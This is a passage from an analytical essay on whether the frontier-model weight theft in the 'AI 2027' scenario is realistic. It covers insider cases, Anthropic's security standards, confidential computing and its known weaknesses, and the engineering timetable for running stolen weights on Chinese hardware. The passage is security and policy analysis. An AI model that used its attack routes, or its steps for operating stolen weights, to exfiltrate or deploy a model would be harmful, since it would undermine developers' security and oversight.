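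Google had many of the usual defenses. It restricted the files to employees whose jobs required them, logged file transfers, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious behavior. It compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and limited network access for anyone traveling to China. But Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the files, and another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

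Google caught a later upload much faster. Ding copied more files on December 2, 2023, and by December 8 an investigator was questioning him. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything and didn't mention the more than 500 files he had taken earlier. Google found those three weeks later. It hadn't searched the history of his network activity until it learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese startup at an investor conference in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

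In a later indictment, the US Department of Justice raised the number of files to more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a specialized network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. None of the trade secrets the department described were model weights. Such information could help a rival build the machines that train and run models, but it wouldn't provide a finished model.

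The stolen material was also much smaller than the checkpoint in *AI 2027*. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than one 400,000th of the checkpoint's size. Even if diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, a limit on outbound traffic tight enough to protect weights would have let them through in minutes. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can miss an insider who takes documents, but much weaker evidence that it would miss one who takes weights.

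The case doesn't prove that China's government was involved. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

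On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was then appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

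If a disorganized thief could go undetected for 19 months, a trained spy with a foreign government's help could presumably stay hidden for at least as long. That supports the part of *AI 2027* in which Chinese intelligence collects research secrets from OpenBrain for years.

### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard covers attacks by state programs that target many organizations indiscriminately and by what Anthropic calls basic insiders, employees who neither have nor can request access to systems that process weights. It doesn't cover attacks by states that target the company specifically or by "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request that access.

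The standard does not cover the administrator in *AI 2027*, both because this person already has access to the model's servers and because they work for a foreign state. A company could fully meet the standard without promising to stop them.

Anthropic drew the line there because it designed ASL-3 mainly to keep people with basic technical training from using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to what a capable state could already do. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Agent-2, which China wants because it speeds up AI research.

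The exclusion also reflects a real limit in Anthropic's defenses. When Anthropic announced the protections, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it acknowledged that stopping them, or states with novel methods of attack, would take more investment in security than it had made so far. Its August report still excluded both groups.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. It also plans ambitious research on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers.

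The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Developers of such models should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Developers should also make a similar case about leading states stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks making that case would probably require security around RAND's SL4. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors don't.

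Agent-2 would probably be close to the point where the recommendations apply. One of Anthropic's criteria is that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In its illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress alone. The yearly algorithmic gain would then be 27-fold, which combined with three times the computing power also gives 81. By this measure, OpenBrain should have had protection against both the insider and the state behind the theft.

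### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

A company that rents computers also has to worry about insiders it doesn't employ. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centers, where their staff maintain the machines. In late 2025, an outside critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic saw no exception for teams at cloud companies. With a senior executive's backing, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to servers that hold Claude's weights. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

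The critic thought such a theft unlikely because a cloud company would be taking an enormous legal and commercial risk. The critic's main objection was that Anthropic had made a promise it didn't seem able to keep.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud platforms, but couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Anthropic's May 2025 report also required outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders.

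A second person from Anthropic argued that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders already covered the critic's example. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that if it meant anyone with access to machines that process weights, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 readers would expect.

The person from Anthropic then said they had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and weren't sure why the policy was worded more broadly. They didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. They guessed that anyone else who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but weren't confident. The critic pointed out that, under this narrower reading, data center staff were again among the people Anthropic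 had promised to stop.

The critic has the stronger argument about wording. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how well the cloud companies protect their machines from their own staff, which neither side could demonstrate in public. Anthropic kept the broad definition in its February 2026 report, so the ambiguity remained.

Group size also matters for foreign espionage, since a group of thousands is much more likely than a group of 100 to include a compromised person. But Dean's rates are for AI company staff with research secrets and may not apply to data center technicians.

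### What confidential computing promises

Cloud companies have strong commercial reasons to protect customers from their own employees. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff have no way to reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic of Anthropic's policy answered that researchers have a long record of breaking into machines they can physically handle.

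Confidential computing builds a similar protection into the processor. The weights arrive at the server encrypted. The processor produces a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the software running on it, and the owner's key system releases the decryption key only if both match the expected values. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

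This prevents the server's administrator, the cloud provider's staff and any other program on the machine from reading the weights. It closes the gap that two-party authorization can leave, because an administrator can still log in to the server but can't read the weights on it. It doesn't shut out the people who approve the software or run the key system, so a company still has to divide those powers to keep any one person from holding them all.

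Researchers have repeatedly broken systems of this kind. Some published attacks required physical access to the machine. Others used only software, but usually started with a high level of control over the server, such as an administrator might have. Chipmakers have generally responded to the software attacks with updates. They tend not to promise that their products will withstand physical attacks, and leave that protection to whoever runs the building. A remote administrator therefore needs a software flaw that the company hasn't fixed, while someone in the server hall can try attacks that updates are unlikely to stop.

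It isn't clear whether leading companies protect their weights this way. Dean assumed that important parts of their security probably relied on technology such as Nvidia's confidential computing. But Anthropic didn't name it among the main measures in its May 2025 report or the ten controls it listed in February 2026. The company has published a paper on what confidential inference would require, but that doesn't show that Claude's weights depend on it. Anthropic may still use confidential computing, since it doesn't list all its controls and redacts some details.

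### How demanding the key theft is

In *AI 2027*, the attackers obtain keys for about 25 servers within the two hours. A physical attack would be hard to carry out that quickly. If the transfer left 90 minutes for everything else, one person would have under four minutes per server, in a building with guards and cameras. The job would be easier if one server's keys opened the rest, which depends on how OpenBrain distributes them. Even then, the insider's administrator credentials don't necessarily include permission to enter the server hall.

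A software flaw unknown to the chipmaker fits much better. The attackers could prepare for months on their own copies of the hardware and then use the flaw on many servers in quick succession. Finding such a flaw and keeping it secret would be a serious project, but well within the means of a top-priority state operation (OC5 on RAND's scale). The chipmaker might fix the flaw before the attackers use it, which would give Chinese intelligence a good reason not to wait too long for a better model.

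Stealing the key is the hardest step for the attackers inside OpenBrain in the scene, and an insider's credentials wouldn't be enough for it. If a company didn't use confidential computing for its weights, attackers could skip this step, because an administrator with full control of a server can generally read its memory.

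## How long it takes to run the stolen model

DeepCent needs the stolen keys a second time when the pieces reach China, because it can't read the checkpoint without them. Even then it has only a file. Turning the file into a research workforce takes six stages:

1. Decrypt the pieces and put the checkpoint back together.
2. Reconstruct the architecture and the software for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs.
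3. Get a first correct output.
4. Serve the model efficiently, so that each chip produces as many tokens as it can.
5. Run many copies at once.
6. Train the model further.

Decryption should take hours at most, and several machines could share the work. The later stages are harder to time because there is no public record of anyone running a stolen frontier model. But companies regularly release the weights of very large models, and engineers elsewhere quickly try to run them, which provides dates and speeds for most of the stages.

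### What the weights leave out

A checkpoint is a set of tables of numbers. The file includes the size of each table and often its name, so an engineer can learn much about the architecture from it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on thieves' motives, Dave Banerjee argues that weights reveal little beyond the architecture. The thief would have to get several other things elsewhere to run the model.

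| Missing part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Sets the exact order of calculations | The tables fit together in many ways, most of them wrong |
| Tokenizer | Translates between text and the numbers a model reads | The output is a string of numbers for unknown fragments of text |
| Number formats | Specify how to read the stored bits and scale them | The weights come out wrong |
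| Low-level programs | Do the heavy arithmetic quickly on one type of chip | The model runs, but very slowly |
| Agent tools | Let the model run code, use files and work for hours | The model can answer questions but can't do research by itself |

How long the reconstruction takes depends mostly on whether the thief also has the code. In the LessWrong discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one commenter estimates that starting from the weights alone would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the architecture. For comparison, the commenter says outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's open model Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation.

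According to the same reply, the question is unrealistic because anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal important parts of the code too. AI 2027 assumes this as well, since its Chinese spies have occasionally taken code from OpenBrain. But the code has to match the model, so software from the time of Agent-1 would help only to the extent that Agent-2 has the same design.

### The chips needed to hold one copy

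A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the accelerators' own memory, so the minimum number of accelerators is the file size divided by the memory per accelerator, rounded up.

Nvidia's GB300 has 288 GB of memory per chip, according to *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The common version of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip widely used in China, has 96 GB. Huawei's Ascend 910C is usually listed at 128 GB.

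A running model also needs working memory, mainly for the key-value cache, a record of each conversation that grows with every token. *DeepSeek R1*, SGLang's guide to running that model with its open-source software, lists eight 80 GB Nvidia H100s for a 4-bit copy. Together they have 640 GB of memory, while the model's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 GB at 4 bits. The table below follows this example and assumes that a model needs twice as much memory as its weights take up.

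| Chip | 3 TB, weights only | 3 TB with working memory | 10 TB, weights only | 10 TB with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 (288 GB) | 11 | 21 | 35 | 70 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 24 | 47 | 79 | 157 |
| Nvidia H20 (96 GB) | 32 | 63 | 105 | 209 |

One rack of 72 GB300s has just enough memory to hold a 10 TB model and run it. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, could hold eight copies of the scene's 3 TB model or two of a 10 TB model.

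The allowance for working memory could be much too low or too high. The *Compute Forecast*, AI 2027's supplement on computing power, gives an example in which the weights take 5 TB, the cache 11 TB and everything else 1.8 TB. That is enough to serve 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens at once. At the same ratio of total memory to weights, a 3 TB model would need 38 GB300s, 84 Ascends or 112 H20s. Newer designs need much less memory for the cache. According to NVIDIA, the V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek use 90% less than its V3.2.

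Precision can also change the count. The H20 has no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic, and the Ascend 910C has none for FP8. If Agent-2's weights were 4-bit and DeepCent had to expand them to 8 bits, the model would take up twice as much memory. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, the research organization behind SGLang, includes H20 setups that avoid this by keeping the weights at 4 bits and doing the arithmetic at 8.

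In every case, one copy needs between a dozen and a few hundred chips. Many Chinese companies have enough, so memory wouldn't stop DeepCent from getting a first answer out of Agent-2.

### How soon outsiders run a new model

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on July 11, 2025. Nine days later, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described running the model on 128 Nvidia H200 chips. The engineers could build on their earlier work on DeepSeek's R1 because the two models have very similar architectures.

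DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on April 24, 2026, was a harder test because it has 1.6 trillion parameters and a new way of handling long texts. On launch day, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced software that let outsiders run the model on Nvidia chips and train it further.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports much worse results on other hardware and software. On AMD's MI355X chip, the model at first gave each user only one or two tokens per second, slower than most people read.

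Nvidia's own program for running models, TensorRT-LLM, had a different problem. One of its components handled only models with an internal width of 4,096, so the program stopped with an error message on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the message without fixing the cause, and for more than a week the program produced corrupted output under its default settings. Shan and colleagues found the bug and wrote the fix.

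The stolen model may produce output before it produces correct output, because a mistake in reconstructing it doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The mistake may only make the model somewhat less capable, and a thief who had never used the original could take that for the model's normal ability.

### From working to efficient

A model that works on the first day is usually far from efficient. Better software raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on Nvidia's GB300 from about 2,200 tokens per second per chip at launch to about 11,200 in June, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. A thief who stopped at the launch-day version would get only about a fifth of the output its chips could produce, and DeepCent can't do without the rest.

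The AMD chip improved far more because it started so low. Its speed rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second in 26 days, after 31 improvements to the code. SemiAnalysis found that a comparable Nvidia chip, the B200, was still about five times as fast at ordinary serving speeds. On paper the AMD chip has more memory and slightly more computing power, so nearly all of the remaining gap came from the software.

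The best-documented attempt to match a developer's own efficiency took longer. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in late December 2024, and the SGLang team published its results a little over four months later, on May 5, 2025. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that came within about 6% of DeepSeek's published speed for reading prompts and 7% for writing answers. The team simulated a perfectly balanced workload for the first comparison and one of DeepSeek's techniques for the second. The system wrote answers about five times as fast as a simpler setup on the same chips.

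The SGLang team had a great deal of help from material DeepSeek had published: a description of its system, performance measurements and three of the software libraries it used. A thief who stole only OpenBrain's weights would have no such material. If the thief also stole OpenBrain's inference code, they would have the complete system, but OpenBrain would have tuned it for chips such as the GB300, and DeepCent may have few of those.

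### Moving the model to Huawei chips

In the story, China gets its computing power by smuggling banned chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind. So DeepCent has to adapt Agent-2 to several kinds of hardware, each with its own low-level programs.

The best evidence on Chinese chips comes from Huawei. For *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 Ascend chips. They reported the results in June, about five months after the model came out. The Ascend can't calculate in FP8, so they converted the model to INT8, a different 8-bit format, without retraining it. The converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests, including AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where it got 79.0% against 78.1%.

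The table below compares speeds per chip for the same model, with prompts of roughly 4,000 tokens. The H20 figures are the per-server speeds from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) divided by eight, the number of chips in each server. The other figures come from Zuo and colleagues.

| System | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, Nvidia H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
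| DeepSeek's own measurements, Nvidia H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang, Nvidia H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang, Nvidia H20 | about 2,060 | about 710 |

Huawei's system generated answers at about 89% of the H100's speed. Its often-quoted 6,688 input tokens per second assumes a perfectly balanced workload. Huawei has an interest in good results, and the setups differ too much for small gaps to be meaningful. Still, a Chinese chip can evidently run a leading model at a respectable speed after months of work by skilled engineers.

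Officially, the delay had disappeared by the time of DeepSeek-V4. Huawei's whole line of Ascend systems and other Chinese chips supported the model at launch. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, this was the first time Chinese chips had collectively supported a model at launch, and chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. But the South China Morning Post reported that Huawei and DeepSeek had worked closely together before the release. Even so, DeepSeek warned that it couldn't serve V4 at full volume until the second half of the year, when it expected newer Ascend chips.

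A thief can't arrange that kind of collaboration with OpenBrain, so the older lag of months is the better guide to how long it would take to get a stolen model running on Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, which would make the work harder.

### How a stolen model differs from a released one

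A company that releases a model wants people to use it, so it publishes the tokenizer, working code and a technical report, and answers questions. DeepCent would have to get the same information from stolen code that OpenBrain wrote for its own staff, with references to internal systems DeepCent has never seen.

DeepCent would also have trouble checking that it was running Agent-2 correctly. Huawei's team could send the same questions to DeepSeek's public service and compare the answers, but DeepCent couldn't do this because OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2. A spy could supply sample outputs or test scores, which would be far easier to smuggle out than weights, but DeepCent would need to have planned for that.

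The thief has some advantages too. DeepCent employs many of China's best AI engineers, has its government's full support and has been planning for this since mid-2026. If its spies had already supplied the architecture, it could write most of the software before the theft and test it with random numbers in place of the weights. It also only needs a model that its own researchers can use, not a polished product that can serve millions of customers.

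Agent-2 can also help with the work. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that AIs can shorten the time it takes to adapt to a stolen model. This could begin while the model is still running badly. One of the first AMD tests ran at 2.4 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, a single conversation would produce about 200,000 tokens a day, and a model nearly as good as the top human research engineers could write a lot of useful code with that many. Greenblatt also thinks that China's adaptation time gets shorter as its AI industry grows stronger.

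The releases suggest a rough timetable for a capable thief who has the matching code.

| Stage | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted, complete checkpoint | Hours | Hours |
| First correct output | Days to two weeks | Two weeks to two months |
| Good efficiency | One to four months | Two to six months |

These ranges are inferred from models that outsiders could freely study. An unusual architecture could lengthen any of these times, and help from Agent-2 could considerably shorten the time in the last row.

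### From one copy to a research workforce

Agent-2 is valuable to OpenBrain because thousands of copies work in parallel, and running them takes far more hardware than holding the weights. A "copy" here is one conversation or task, and many copies share one set of weights. In Huawei's test, 160 of the chips generated answers for 15,360 conversations at once, at about 20 tokens per second for each conversation. When the engineers required roughly 67 tokens per second for each conversation, the same chips could handle only 1,280.

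The scenario's computing supplement gives OpenBrain about 300,000 copies in early 2027, running at an average of 230 tokens per second. They take up computing power equal to 400,000 Nvidia H100s, a mere 6% of what the company has. (The supplement assumes a larger model than the one in the theft scene, so a 3 TB Agent-2 might need less.)

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At the scenario's ratio of copies to computing power, it could run about 60,000 copies of the model, and five such sites would match OpenBrain's research workforce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

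China probably makes enough chips to run 300,000 copies of the model. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. At the scenario supplement's figure of 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the year's 910Cs equal roughly 540,000 H100s. DeepCent would need about three-quarters of them to run 300,000 copies. Even 30,000 copies would be a large addition to its research staff.

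But running copies is only a small part of what an AI company does with its chips. In early 2027, OpenBrain uses 30% of its computing power for training, 27% for generating training data and 14% for experiments. DeepCent would have to do all of this with much less computing power. The shortage may be worst in the fast memory that inference depends on. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much of this memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

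### The months after the theft in AI 2027

AI 2027 says little about the engineering. After the theft in February, DeepCent "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently" to speed up its own research. By August it has tested, deployed and further trained the model. Six months is enough for every stage in the timetable above, even on Huawei chips. The story's earlier date, about a month after the theft, is believable for a version that does useful work on DeepCent's Nvidia chips, but too early for one that runs efficiently on the whole mixed fleet.

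The delay hurts DeepCent because Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain makes three months of ordinary algorithmic progress during each month DeepCent spends on engineering. The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the original keeps improving and Agent-3 follows in March.

The story therefore depends on further training. By August, DeepCent's AIs multiply its research progress by ten instead of three, which the theft alone can't account for. DeepCent must have improved the model a great deal, partly with research secrets from its last spy at OpenBrain.

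Training is also where Chinese hardware is weakest. The South China Morning Post reported in the spring of 2026 that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others like it.

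DeepCent's task is easier than Meituan's because the stolen model has already gone through the initial training on huge amounts of text. The remaining work is mostly reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate many attempts. Ascend chips handle this kind of work, called inference, well, so DeepCent could keep its Nvidia chips for updating the weights.

In August, DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. AI 2027 gives this as the main reason DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace. That fits the evidence from open-weight models. Their software problems caused delays of weeks or months and then mostly went away, while a shortage of chips lasts much longer.

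The scenario may even overestimate DeepCent's computing power. Its supplement puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 60 million H100s on average between March and August 2027. A tenth of that is 6 million, or about 74 data centers like the one in Inner Mongolia. China has many other data centers, including some with Nvidia chips, and will have more by then, but 6 million is a very large number to reach within a year.

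Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion. He expects that China would probably steal key early models if powerful AI came soon, so the two sides would have roughly equal models and differ mainly in how much computing power they have, how long they need to adapt and how well they use the AIs. He considers computing power the most important of these, and concludes that export controls need to cover chips for inference as well as those suited to large training runs. Nvidia's H20, for example, has only 15% of the computing speed of the earlier H800 at 8 bits, but it has more memory, so it takes fewer of them to hold a stolen model.

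The weights are worth much less to a thief with few chips. Banerjee argues that Russia, for example, couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the hardware and scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the model had been secret, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. The developer could also identify its model more easily if the thief sold access, for instance by entering a secret phrase it had trained the model to recognize.

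Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which the thief can use privately. Agent-2 is such a model, and DeepCent has a research program for it to speed up. Russia also tries to steal the weights in AI 2027 and fails, but it has no notable AI project of its own and would have had much less use for them.

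## What security specialists say about the whole operation

The engineering evidence covers each step of the theft separately, but a plan can fail even if every step is possible on its own. Security specialists have also judged the operation as a whole, in polls, reports and online arguments. Most of their published opinions are about whether a state could or will steal a leading model, and few are about how long the theft would take.

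### The workshop polls

Dean drew on two anonymous polls of security professionals. The first took place at a workshop in Berkeley, California, in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
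| If AI security became the government's top defense priority, with over $100 billion, a frontier AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

Twenty-one of 27 is 78%, which Dean called a strong consensus. But people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than the average security engineer. Even if the 27 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. The count also mixes people who think a theft slightly more likely than not with people who are nearly certain of it.

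Neither poll included a question about theft within hours. The statement that a theft will happen allowed a little over five years and any method, so it would come true if a state copied a model's weights over four months in 2029, even if a two-hour theft were impossible. Dean's security levels use a limit of two months.

The poll is also weak support for the scenario's date. Someone who thought theft before 2030 was 80% likely, and that the risk was the same in each of the 61 months after the workshop, would put the monthly risk at about 2.6%.

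In an online forecasting session in January 2025, a second group of about ten people estimated a 47% chance that if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. They gave a 42% chance that OpenAI's giant Stargate data center, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both figures upward to suit a story in which AI and government involvement advance quickly. With so few participants, either number could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

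The 47% figure doesn't fit well with the scene, in which the White House learns of the theft almost at once. These participants thought it slightly more likely than not that the US government would remain unaware for at least a month. Some may have been imagining a quiet theft rather than a smash and grab.

### RAND's judgment and its later use

In 2024, RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its researchers thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

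The weights are hard to protect partly because there are so many ways to steal them. The researchers listed 38, in nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Excellent protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Encrypting the weights on the main servers, for example, is little help if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. The researchers also expected public evidence to understate the danger, because many national security experts told them that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

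RAND's conclusion supports the view that a state could steal a model's weights, but it doesn't imply that the state could do so quickly, because a defense that is certain to fail eventually can still hold for months.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outbound data, the defense that matters most against a fast theft. Some considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Even a loose cap rules out a two-hour transfer, which supports the first group's view that limits are useful. The second group is more convincing about the harm to legitimate use, at least for a company that moves its weights between sites every day.

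Anthropic (2026) repeated RAND's phrase "currently not possible" in February, when it announced the third version of its safety policy. The company used it to illustrate why it might be unable to put the strongest protections in place by itself.

Even in its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests only security around SL4. RAND designed that level to stop a leading state's standard operations, but not its top-priority ones. A company could follow the recommendation and still have no assurance of stopping the theft in AI 2027.

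The judgment Anthropic quoted was almost two years old, so it isn't new evidence about defenses in 2026, but newer assessments reach similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of companies' internal models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. IAPS's policy paper *After Mythos* describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable states, and Anthropic's own August risk report says much the same.

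### Whether anyone can build a strong enough defense

Some specialists think SL5 is achievable with enough work. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk, described the group's aim as giving American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centers that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centers and hopes to chart a path to real ones by 2028. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, wants the government to take part, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

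Even these optimists don't expect the defense to be ready before the theft in AI 2027. Three years after Thiergart's talk is May 2028, 15 months after China steals Agent-2 in the scenario.

Others doubt that existing buildings can ever meet the standard. Edouard and Jeremie Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), found gaps in digital and physical security that would let a competent adversary easily obtain sensitive technology. During their research, they visited a large company's data center with former US special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can upgrade to the necessary level. *Can the US Prevent AGI from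 Being Stolen?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares the task with the secrecy around Los Alamos and argues that preventing theft would take unprecedented security.

Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws currently favors attackers and may do so for some time. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that groups linked to China and three other states have already used AI agents at every stage from scouting a target to taking data out. An attack that needed a large team when RAND interviewed its experts might need fewer people now.

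These specialists write about state theft in general, so their arguments bear only indirectly on the two-hour timetable. Some warn of security gaps, which strengthens the case that a state could get in, while others are designing defenses and strengthen the case that a company could stop such a theft after years of work.

### Two years against a top-priority attack

Informed people can disagree widely about security at AI companies. Greenblatt argued online that a company whose AI speeds up its research tenfold needs "state-proof" security, and predicted a huge scramble to achieve it. A commenter called jbash, who described having escaped from a career in formal security, replied that state-proof security does not exist.

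Greenblatt then defined security as state-proof if a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights in two years. jbash took "top-priority" to mean one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, on par with the government's own survival, and replied that nobody could get even 80% protection against that. Greenblatt had meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which corresponds to OC5 on RAND's scale. jbash accepted that this was a lower bar but still thought it unreasonable to expect a company to protect "a file that's in use" for two years.

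jbash had two reasons. RAND's measures left out many standard techniques of human spies, so they might fail even if a company adopted all of them. And companies wouldn't adopt them, because complete isolation and strict control of suppliers would cost too much. jbash recalled telling organizations what their stated goal required, hearing that they wouldn't do it, and watching them install a weak substitute that they treated as equivalent. Asked for a better plan, jbash preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, since they would have to admit that their defenses would probably fail.

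Greenblatt's standard is demanding. If the risk is constant, an 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years means a risk of only 0.9% to 1.8% in every two-month period. Dean's definition of level 5 allows 5%. A company that faced a new attempt every two months, with a 5% risk each time, would have only a 54% chance of keeping its weights for two years (0.95^12). This overstates the danger, because real top-priority operations take longer than two months to prepare, but even a company that stops almost every attempt can lose its weights if the attempts continue.

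jbash's argument about adoption is more convincing than the one about spy techniques, which is harder to assess because jbash didn't list them. Anthropic's doubts in May 2026 about isolated networks fit the adoption argument well, though the company had built prototypes by October. Neither side's position settles whether the scene is realistic. OpenBrain has had Agent-2 for only a month or two when the model is stolen, so a defense could fail jbash's two-year test and still have protected Agent-2 until Agent-3 replaced it.

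### A chain of demanding steps

The scene requires many things to go right in a row, which makes it easy to doubt. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the chance of the whole chain is the product of the individual chances:

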